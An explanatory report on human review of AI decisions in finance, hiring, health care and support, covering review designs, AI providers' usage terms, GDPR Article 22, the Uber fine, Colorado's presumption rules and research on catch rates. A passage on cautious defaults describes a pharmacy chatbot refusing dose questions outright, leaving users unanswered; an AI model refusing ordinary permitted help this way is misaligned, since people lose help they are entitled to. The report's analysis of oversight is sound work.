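# Human review of AI decisions in finance, hiring, health care and customer support

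## What a human review step is, and why deployers default to it

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an AI system has produced and approves, changes or rejects it before it affects anyone. Banks do this with loan decisions, employers with shortlists of applicants, hospitals with scan readings, insurers with claims, and many kinds of companies with support chatbots' replies. The human review step is the point at which the person must act. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to serve people or make decisions about them, as distinct from the company that built it.

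Having a person read every file adds wages and delay to each one, including those the system got right. The review helps only when the system was wrong and the person notices. Much of the argument over human review is about whether the errors caught justify the added wages and delay, which depends first on what kind of check the deployer has set up.

### Review, monitoring and appeal

In a human review step, a person must approve an AI's recommendation before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer may have to sign off on a bank model's recommendation to refuse a loan before the refusal letter goes out. In monitoring, the AI acts without prior approval while a person watches and can intervene, as when a supervisor follows a retailer's chatbot conversations live. An appeal happens after the decision, as when a job applicant rejected by a screening tool asks for a recruiter to read the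 application again.

Review steps, monitoring and appeals differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Under a review step, the letter stays in the queue. Under monitoring, the reply reaches the customer, and on appeal, the rejection stands. This test is more reliable than the name on a settings page. For example, a tool that "requires approval" but releases each item after 24 hours without a response provides monitoring with a delay.

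Official usage is looser. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This definition covers both the retailer's supervisor and the loan officer. The EDPS regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. An operator is guaranteed that chance only if there is a review step.

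People who work with AI daily mix these arrangements. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. They found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Much of the effort was preventive. The sample is small, and a developer checking code is better placed than a claims clerk checking a medical judgement, but the finding is a reminder that a deployer can also limit what reaches the reviewer.

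### The forms a cautious default takes

Deployers do this with a cautious default, which makes the system refuse, hold or hand over a case unless someone has decided it may act alone.

Refusal is the bluntest form of human review. A pharmacy's chatbot that gets a question about a patient's dose declines to answer and suggests calling the pharmacist. This is easy for the deployer but leaves the user without an answer. With a hold, the system completes its work but cannot release it. For example, an insurer's denial letter is ready but waits for a claims examiner. In a draft-only arrangement, the system cannot act at all. It writes a reply to a patient's message, and the doctor edits and sends it, which makes the doctor the author in name, though not necessarily in substance. A hand-over transfers the case or conversation to a person, as when a bank's support bot passes on a customer who disputes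 a payment, and it works only if someone is available to take over.

Most of these forms appear in working systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 20 teams that had deployed or piloted agents. One team's agent writes bug reports for engineers and cannot change the live system. Another proposes repairs that an engineer must carry out. Two teams, one of which automates getting insurers' approval for treatment, use selective review, in which a person sees only some cases, chosen by risk, uncertainty or a fixed rule. In both systems, a language model scores the confidence of each answer, and experts review the low-scoring cases and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

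One of the flawed assumptions the EDPS lists is that a system will hand control to a person when a case is unusual. A system may register high uncertainty and still proceed, unless its designers gave it a way to defer. It can also fail without registering any uncertainty, for example when it does not recognise the signs of a heart attack. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a British general-practice service used. A BBC investigation in 2020 found that the checker could not consistently identify critical symptoms.

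### Why deployers choose caution

A manager who will be held responsible for an AI system's wrong decisions has good reason to accept the delays that human review causes. If an insurer's system wrongly denies a treatment and nobody checked the decision, there is a named patient and a dated letter, and a journalist may report the case. If the insurer instead holds 500 sound approvals for two days each, patients wait a total of 1,000 days, but probably no one complains about the review setting. The delays may well do more harm, but it is spread across many patients and hardly anyone traces it to a decision. This is reasoning from incentives, and no survey here measures it directly, but it fits what Pan and colleagues heard. Teams deployed inside their own organisation first, because errors there did less damage, and they required human approval at critical steps of systems that face outsiders.

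Deployers also use human review because they often have no fast, automatic way to tell whether an output is right. A programmer can run code against tests, but feedback on an agent that handles insurance approvals arrives late, as a financial loss or a patient's delayed treatment. Three-quarters of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known answers. They relied instead on feedback from users and experts, monitoring of the system in use, and A/B tests, which compare how two versions perform with real users. Monitoring and A/B tests show how a system performs over many cases after its outputs have gone out, whereas a reviewer can stop a wrong output before it goes out.

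Review can also take little time compared with the time an agent saves. Of 53 surveyed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams reported that agents working at that pace were still ten times faster than the human baseline. If a task used to take an afternoon, ten minutes of checking preserves most of the gain. But in the same survey, 80% of practitioners had built their agents to raise productivity and 72% to cut hours of human work, and every minute of review reduces those benefits. This gives deployers a motive to keep review minimal even when they have reason to include it.

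Liability strengthens the first motive. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, expect the public and regulators to hold financial firms and their senior managers responsible for the AI models the firms use. They describe a trade-off between the speed of automation and the safety of human intervention. In some fields the law requires a person to be involved. Where only a licensed doctor or lawyer may give a certain kind of advice, a deployer that lets a chatbot give it unreviewed takes a legal risk even if the advice is good.

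### What the AI providers' terms require

Most deployers also have a contract to consider. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of industry respondents used models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and 35% used models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both companies tell customers to keep a person involved in high-stakes decisions, and both revised their wording in October 2026.

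Anthropic's rules are more detailed. The law firm Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that they took their present form on 8 October, with effect from 12 November 2026. Under the *Usage Policy*, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, "with the authority to change or modify it", before an individual receives it as advice or anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The deployer must also tell the individual that AI produced the recommendation.

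Eleven areas count as high-risk:

- legal advice
- medical advice
- personal finance
- credit
- insurance
- housing
- employment
- education and credentials
- access to health care
- public benefits and services
- legal status and adjudication

The employment entry covers ranking candidates as well as rejecting them, so the rule applies when a recruiter works down an AI-ordered list. It does not cover applying a fixed formula where the model does not assess the individual.

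Where the law permits, Anthropic waives human review for certain decisions that go wholly in the person's favour: paying an insurance claim, approving cover for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a health service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A reduced payment or a conditional approval does not qualify. The exemption does not cover loans or jobs, so a lender using Claude needs human review even to approve a loan.

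The scope of the requirements has changed between versions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, which announced the 2025 version, limited them to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The 2026 policy does not have that limit and instead excludes business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* notes that the 2026 policy also leaves out the automatic publishing of articles, which the previous version treated as high-risk.

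OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, has a shorter rule that bars customers from using its services for "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. Its twelve example areas include employment, credit, insurance and medicine. The policy does not define review or specify who is fit to do it, and it has no exemption for favourable outcomes. For ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* uses the looser phrase "human involvement".

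OpenAI has a separate rule on licensed advice. The 2025 version, quoted in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, barred providing tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". In the new version, the prohibition applies to building or offering AI tools that provide such advice to others, which places the duty more clearly on the deployer.

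A customer who breaks these rules can lose access to the service, which is a serious threat to a company that has built a product on it. The rules seem hard to enforce, however. The providers can monitor what passes through their systems, but they probably couldn't tell from that whether a loan officer read the file or clicked through it.

### How far deployed systems are limited in practice

The best-known figures come from Pan and colleagues, who ran their interviews and survey between April and November 2025. They received 306 valid survey responses and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot. For 60 systems, respondents reported how many steps the system ran before a human intervened. The number was at most 10 for 68% of these systems and fewer than five for 47%. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows that people had laid out in advance.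 Only one team let its agent explore without constraint, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

These numbers show that the systems do little before a person intervenes, but they don't give the share of systems with a review step, because an "intervention" may be no more than a user typing the next request. The paper's figure of 74% relying on human checking doesn't give that share either. It comes from 31 responses to a question about how teams evaluate their systems, and a team can evaluate last month's outputs by hand while sending today's straight to customers. The researchers recruited respondents largely through AI events and their professional networks, and they advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. Models have also changed since 2025.

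According to the lawyers on Mondaq, financial firms in the 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry body, and the accountancy firm EY reported building these safeguards into AI applications: alert systems, performance monitoring, backup systems, guard rails or "soft blocks", and kill switches or "hard blocks". The lawyers don't say how common each is. Most of these safeguards are monitoring measures. A kill switch stops the system for everyone but does not help an applicant who has already been refused.

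Nearly half of banks and insurers are creating jobs for supervising AI agents, according to a survey of 1,100 executives by the consultancy Capgemini, reported by Banking Dive. Three in five of the banks use such agents for loan processing and customer onboarding. Capgemini sells services in this market, and the supervisors may not approve individual cases. Together, the surveys make it likely that most deployers restrict their systems somehow, but it is unclear how many have a person sign off on each consequential decision.

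### Preventing harm, and how to count it

Deployers expect a review step to prevent harm, reassure the people affected, and make someone answerable when things go wrong, but a step can do any one of these without doing the others.

Whether human review prevents harm depends on what the reviewer does with both wrong and correct AI outputs. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. An override is any reviewer decision that differs from the AI output, and the wrongful override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Suppose a lender's model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%, but also changes 19 of the 950 correct ones to wrong ones, a wrongful override rate of 2%. The lender ends up with 20 missed errors and 19 new ones, a total of 39 errors instead of 50.

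Now give the same reviewer a better model, with only 10 errors in 1,000. The reviewer corrects six and spoils about 20, and the lender has some 24 wrong decisions where the model alone would have made 10. In general, if *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is often wrong. A needless refusal and a bad loan harm different people to different degrees, and a reviewer who adds many small errors but removes a few grave ones may still be worth having. But the arithmetic shows why a log of overrides proves little. The first lender's log would list 49 overrides without distinguishing the 30 good ones from the 19 bad ones. To find out how often reviewers are right, a deployer needs cases with known answers, such as seeded errors,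 which are wrong outputs deliberately placed in the queue.

Reviewers can miss errors through rubber-stamping, which is approving outputs without examining them, or through automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated output over contrary evidence. Automation bias can affect even reviewers who examine the case. A loan officer may see that an applicant's payslips do not match the model's income figure, but assume that the model used better information. A radiologist may pass over a shadow because the software did not mark it. Experiments in hiring and lending have measured how strong this bias is. The EDPS concludes that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

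### Reassurance and blame

Reviewers can feel they have checked carefully and still miss a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's work contained a planted defect, either blatant or silent. The researchers separately measured how confident and thorough participants felt, what they visibly did to look for evidence beyond the agent's first output, and whether they found and dealt with the defect. A deployer that asks its reviewers how the work is going learns only how confident and thorough they feel.

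Customers have even less evidence of how well the review works. A letter saying "a specialist has reviewed your application" reassures the applicant equally whether the specialist spent ten minutes or two seconds on it. The EDPS warns that both deployers and the people affected may assume that operators will detect every anomaly. Such reassurance can do harm by weakening the case for any other safeguard.

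Making someone answerable is useful in large firms, where, as the lawyers on Mondaq observe, knowledge of an AI system is scattered among technology, operations, compliance and risk departments. A named reviewer at least gives a complainant somebody to ask. But in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to settle on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

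Her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the errors of operators or pilots, although confusing instruments and automation had made it hard for them to understand what was happening. The office equivalent would be a claims examiner who reviews 200 files a day from a two-line summary of each. If a claim is wrongly denied, the examiner's signature is on the denial, and the firm can call it human error without examining the model or the examiner's workload.

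Anthropic's terms come close to this arrangement. The reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what is delivered or decided" and must have the authority to change the output, but the terms don't mention caseload or how long a review should take. Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to catch fewer errors, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides the system is more exposed to blame than one who wrongly agrees with it. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right.

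One good reply to Elish is that liability often falls on those above the employee. The lawyers on Mondaq expect it to reach firms and senior managers, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. This answers only part of her worry, because a firm that compensates the customer can still dismiss the clerk. Another reply is that her cases are emergencies, in which people had minutes or less, whereas a loan officer can usually put a file aside and ask for more documents. A heavy enough caseload leaves no time for that.

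The strongest reply to Elish is that professionals are routinely responsible for work they did not draft. A senior doctor who countersigns a junior's notes accepts responsibility for the consequences, and patients are better off for it. This is fair because the doctor can question the junior, examine the patient and refuse to sign. Elish objects to responsibility without control, so the objection counts against naming a reviewer only where the deployer has withheld that control. Removing the reviewer would leave the complainant with nobody to ask. Giving the reviewer time, information and a real power to refuse would meet the objection, though the deployer would lose some of the speed it bought the system for.

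## What the law accepts as human review

Whether a reviewer has time, information and real power to refuse also matters in law. Many rules on automated decisions apply only when no person took a genuine part, which gives every deployer a reason to claim that someone did. Lawmakers have responded with a standard often called meaningful human involvement, which separates a real human decision from a formal sign-off. The wording of the standard and the consequences of failing it vary between jurisdictions. A deployer that fails may face extra duties or a fine, which in Uber's case was almost €825 million.

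### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree, such as the refusal of a loan. A deployer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the deployer relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their case and contest the result.

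Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2018, a bank cannot avoid it by having a clerk click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the system's output, their decisions still count as solely automated.

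The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every loan application. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's step counted, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender can't explain the score and the agency, though able to, would have no duty to do so.

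So whether a process with a person at the end counts as human review depends on how closely outcomes follow the score, and the Court gave no percentage. A lender could count how often its loan officers depart from the score, but a low count could mean either that they are copying the score or that they are reading each file and finding that the score was right. Colorado's regulators later faced the same ambiguity.

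### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how its software cut drivers off from the platform between 2018 and 2022. The case began in France, where a human-rights association filed a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

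Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to inflate a fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the authority, permanently removed some of them. The authority objected that Uber had let software make these decisions with no person involved and had not adequately informed the drivers. The temporary suspensions counted as significant decisions because, as CNIL notes, drivers can't earn money while their accounts are blocked.

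Uber says it will appeal. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports the company's claims that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent removals, and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, and it excludes the fraud suspensions.

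A driver who can dispute a suspension has a right of appeal, but earns nothing during the appeal. Uber had a person look at fraud cases before any permanent removal, but this doesn't help it much because the authority treated the suspension as a separate decision. A deployer that uses human reviewers only at the final step can therefore breach Article 22 at the first step. A bank that freezes accounts automatically and has someone look at them a week later may be taking the same risk.

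The authority found no human intervention at all in the decisions it penalised, so the fine does not show how good a review has to be. An earlier case, decided by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, comes closer to showing this. Uber's staff had looked at drivers' cases before the company deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, but the court found the staff's part in those decisions to be little more than symbolic.

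### Colorado's presumption

Colorado specifies what counts as proof of a real review in more detail than most. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The law applies to any tool whose output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

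Colorado's updated AI law has no general exemption for decisions that a person makes or checks. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that an employer whose staff review every output still has all the duties if the output remains a real factor in the decision. The firm adds that an employer would have little reason to buy the tool if its output were not a factor.

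The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process", the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of this kind:

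- The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- They had enough time for that work.
- Their position gave them authority to look into the case themselves.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The deployer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

If a deployer succeeds, the law doesn't apply to its use of the tool. Otherwise, it may still use the tool, but must tell people about it in advance, explain the tool's role in any adverse decision, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

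Business groups criticised the presumption while it was still a draft. The October version applied when the decision-maker had seen the tool's output and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who reached the tool's conclusion on independent grounds. Crenshaw argued that this would penalise accurate tools and remove the incentive to review at all.

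The adopted wording that Staney quotes applies whenever a reviewer has seen the output, even if they rejected the score. It no longer singles out accurate tools, but it covers more reviewers. The worry about incentives looks weaker, because an employer that can prove a real review is exempt from the other duties. Part of the objection remains, because the last kind of evidence on the list is disagreement with the tool. A careful reviewer will seldom disagree with a good tool, so an employer that wants disagreements on file could be tempted to produce some. The evidence about time, authority and other information doesn't have this flaw.

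The wording also seems to let an employer avoid the presumption by having the manager record a decision before opening the score, since the manager then has not reviewed the score before or during the decision. The employer could then use the score only as a later check, and the presumption would probably apply again if the manager reopened the decision because of it.

Colorado's law excludes some influential tools. It does not cover those that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or present information, although a summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job can lead to rejection, just as a low score can. It also excludes fraud prevention, and its employment provisions cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. For both reasons, the law would probably not have applied to Uber's fraud suspensions.

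### The review after a refusal

A person can ask for "meaningful human review" if the tool is covered and the decision goes against them. The Colorado General Assembly defined this as review by a trained individual with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". They must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output. Crenshaw told the Department that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override, which omits the requirements to consider evidence, have enough information about the tool and not default to its output.

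The deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the tool's role. It must answer a request for more information within 15 days. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and under the rules AI "may not assist" in it. These limits give the deployer so much time that an applicant who receives the explanation on day 30 and asks for a review the same day may wait until day 75, by which time someone else has probably started the job. The review is more useful for a loan or an insurance policy, which the deployer can still grant later.

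A deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review (2026), the factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review on these grounds must support its decision with specific evidence. A lender that refuses thousands of small loans can cite the cost of reviewing them, but it will need figures to support this. It is less clear whether a firm could cite a shortage of qualified reviewers if it caused the shortage by not hiring any.

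Only Colorado's attorney general can bring a case under the law. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, a company first has 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks correction is possible. This provision does not cover knowing or repeated violations, and it expires on 1 January 2030.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI has also challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has until 17 December, 28 days from the adoption of the rules, to ask the court to block the law. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The rules become final 20 days after publication.

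### One manager who passes and one who fails

The rules include a hiring example that shows what counts as human review. Suppose two managers each have 12 finalists and an AI match score for each finalist.

The first manager reads work samples, interviews all 12 and also looks at the scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores while deciding, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. The rules don't make her prove that she ignored the scores, which would be close to impossible. Useful evidence might be dated interview notes, a calendar that shows the hours she spent, and a written policy that lets her choose any finalist. Without records, she may be unable to show that she did everything properly, even if she did. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, says firms tracked recruiters' speed, and can't recall anyone asking a recruiter to show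 how they reached a decision.

The second manager opens the ranked list and hires the top name without looking at anything else. He may have the same authority as the first manager and more experience, but he did no independent review, so the presumption stands even if the top candidate was the best. His employer now owes the 11 rejected finalists an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, a review by someone who looks at more than the ranking.

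The first manager's position is weaker if the tool also chose her finalists. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists a separate way to influence a decision, which is to filter or narrow the information that a decision-maker considers. If the tool ranked 300 applicants and she interviewed only 12, she did no more for the other 288 than the second manager did. Reading all 300 applications at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, so presumably many employers will accept the law's duties towards the people the tool screened out and carefully review only the shortlist.

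Article 22 would probably apply to the two managers much as Colorado's law does, but with more serious consequences for the employer. The second manager's decision is effectively automated, so the employer has broken the law unless one of the three exceptions applies. In Colorado, it would only have taken on more duties. After SCHUFA, the company that supplied the score may also have made an automated decision.

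### Britain's looser rule and California's threshold

Britain has moved closer to Colorado's approach. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a significant decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision, so a decision is more likely to count as solely automated if the manager making it relied heavily on a score.

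British deployers may still make most such decisions without human involvement. Article 22C requires them to inform the individual about the decision and allow that person to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which require either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. The second hiring manager could therefore carry on in Britain if his firm offered the Article 22C safeguards and the tool used no sensitive data.

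The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define "meaningful". Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or don't count as meaningful. The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision. An officer who never used that opportunity would still satisfy the wording. The drafters evidently distinguished a chance to intervene from real involvement, and chose the stricter standard for employers and lenders.

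The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote guidance on AI for the old Article 22. The ICO said that for human involvement to be real, reviewers must weigh up the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The guidance does not interpret the new articles, but the new test is similar enough that it remains a sensible guide.

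The ICO's 2024 audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed gender or ethnicity from a name. A manager would not notice either practice by reading the shortlisted applications, however carefully.

California's privacy regulations also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. The first manager meets this test and the second does not, because he analysed nothing. But California applies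 no presumption against a manager who has seen a score, so a business with sparse records is safer there than in Colorado.

When California's regulations apply, a business must offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it. An exception covers tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do a job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Much hiring software may qualify.

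In September 2026, California passed a separate law on firing by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. That bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have had to review the output and gather other evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations. Other laws cover insurers' denials of care and customers' right to reach a human agent.

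### What the EU AI Act adds

The laws on data protection and automated decisions apply mainly to the deployer, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act first places duties on the provider, the company that builds the system. It covers high-risk systems, which include most tools for hiring and for assessing individuals' credit. The provider must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

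Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A supervisor who watches a credit model and can switch it off may satisfy Article 14 even if the individual refusals breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

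An EU amending law has also postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on whether a person must take part in such decisions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a deployer could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. At present that counts against the deployer, because regulators read "necessary" strictly. The proposal is still pending. If it passes, more lenders could automate refusals and have a person review them only when an applicant asks, which is roughly the position in Britain.

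### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In his view, the requirement also legitimises flawed tools. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when it fails. Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

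Colorado's recent history partly supports his second criticism. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes the 2024 law as protecting consumers from algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems. The law that replaced it is narrower and relies on notices, correction of data and human review. Companies that sell tools must disclose the tools' known limitations, and ordinary discrimination law still applies, but an applicant's main new remedy against a bad tool is to ask for a person to review the decision.

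Green wrote about governments, though, and part of his argument applies poorly to private firms. A welfare agency can put an algorithm through public consultation, but thousands of employers are unlikely to do the same for a résumé screener. Many would adopt the tool whether or not the law required a reviewer. For their applicants, the realistic alternative to imperfect review may be no review, which is what the Dutch authority found at Uber.

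The newer rules also address some of his worry about legitimacy, because they make a token reviewer much less useful for protecting the deployer. A signature is enough protection when a policy requires only that a person be involved. In Colorado, the signature of someone who saw the score triggers a presumption against the deployer, and the deployer keeps every duty it hoped to avoid if the review is careless.

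Green's first criticism is harder to answer. The tests in Colorado, California and the EU cover what the reviewer read, how long they had, and whether they could reject the AI's recommendation. None requires the deployer to measure how often its reviewers catch the AI's errors or wrongly override it. Lawmakers have a fair reason for this, since a court can examine a calendar or a job description, but nobody knows for certain which of 12 finalists would have done the job best. Still, the hiring manager who passes Colorado's test may have given the highest-scoring candidate a friendlier interview, which her notes would not show.

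## Deciding which cases a person should see

A reviewer who meets every legal test can still miss errors or add new ones, and each file takes time to read. A deployer that wants review to prevent harm must therefore decide whether people should see every output and, if not, which ones.

### Reviewing everything

Review reduces the number of errors only when *c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. Solving for *e* gives the error rate above which review helps:

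*e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*)

If reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct decisions, reviewing every decision reduces errors only when the AI is wrong more than about 1.6% of the time. The table applies this to a lender that makes 10,000 decisions. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 4% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
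| Wrongful override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors before review | 400 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 240 | 40 |
| Correct decisions that reviewers spoil | 96 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 256 | 159 |

The catch rate is lower for the better model because people tend to notice a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. But even at a catch rate of 60%, errors would rise from 100 to 139.

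The lender may not notice that review has begun to do harm, because its final error count still falls from 256 to 159 after the upgrade. To see the harm, it would have to compare those 159 errors with the 100 that the new model would have made alone.

### What experiments show about adding a person

Experiments suggest that this problem is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 in Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual results, which is a small effect by convention.

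The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments resemble a human review step.

One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it gives deployers a reason to ask whether their reviewers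 would beat the AI on these cases without its help.

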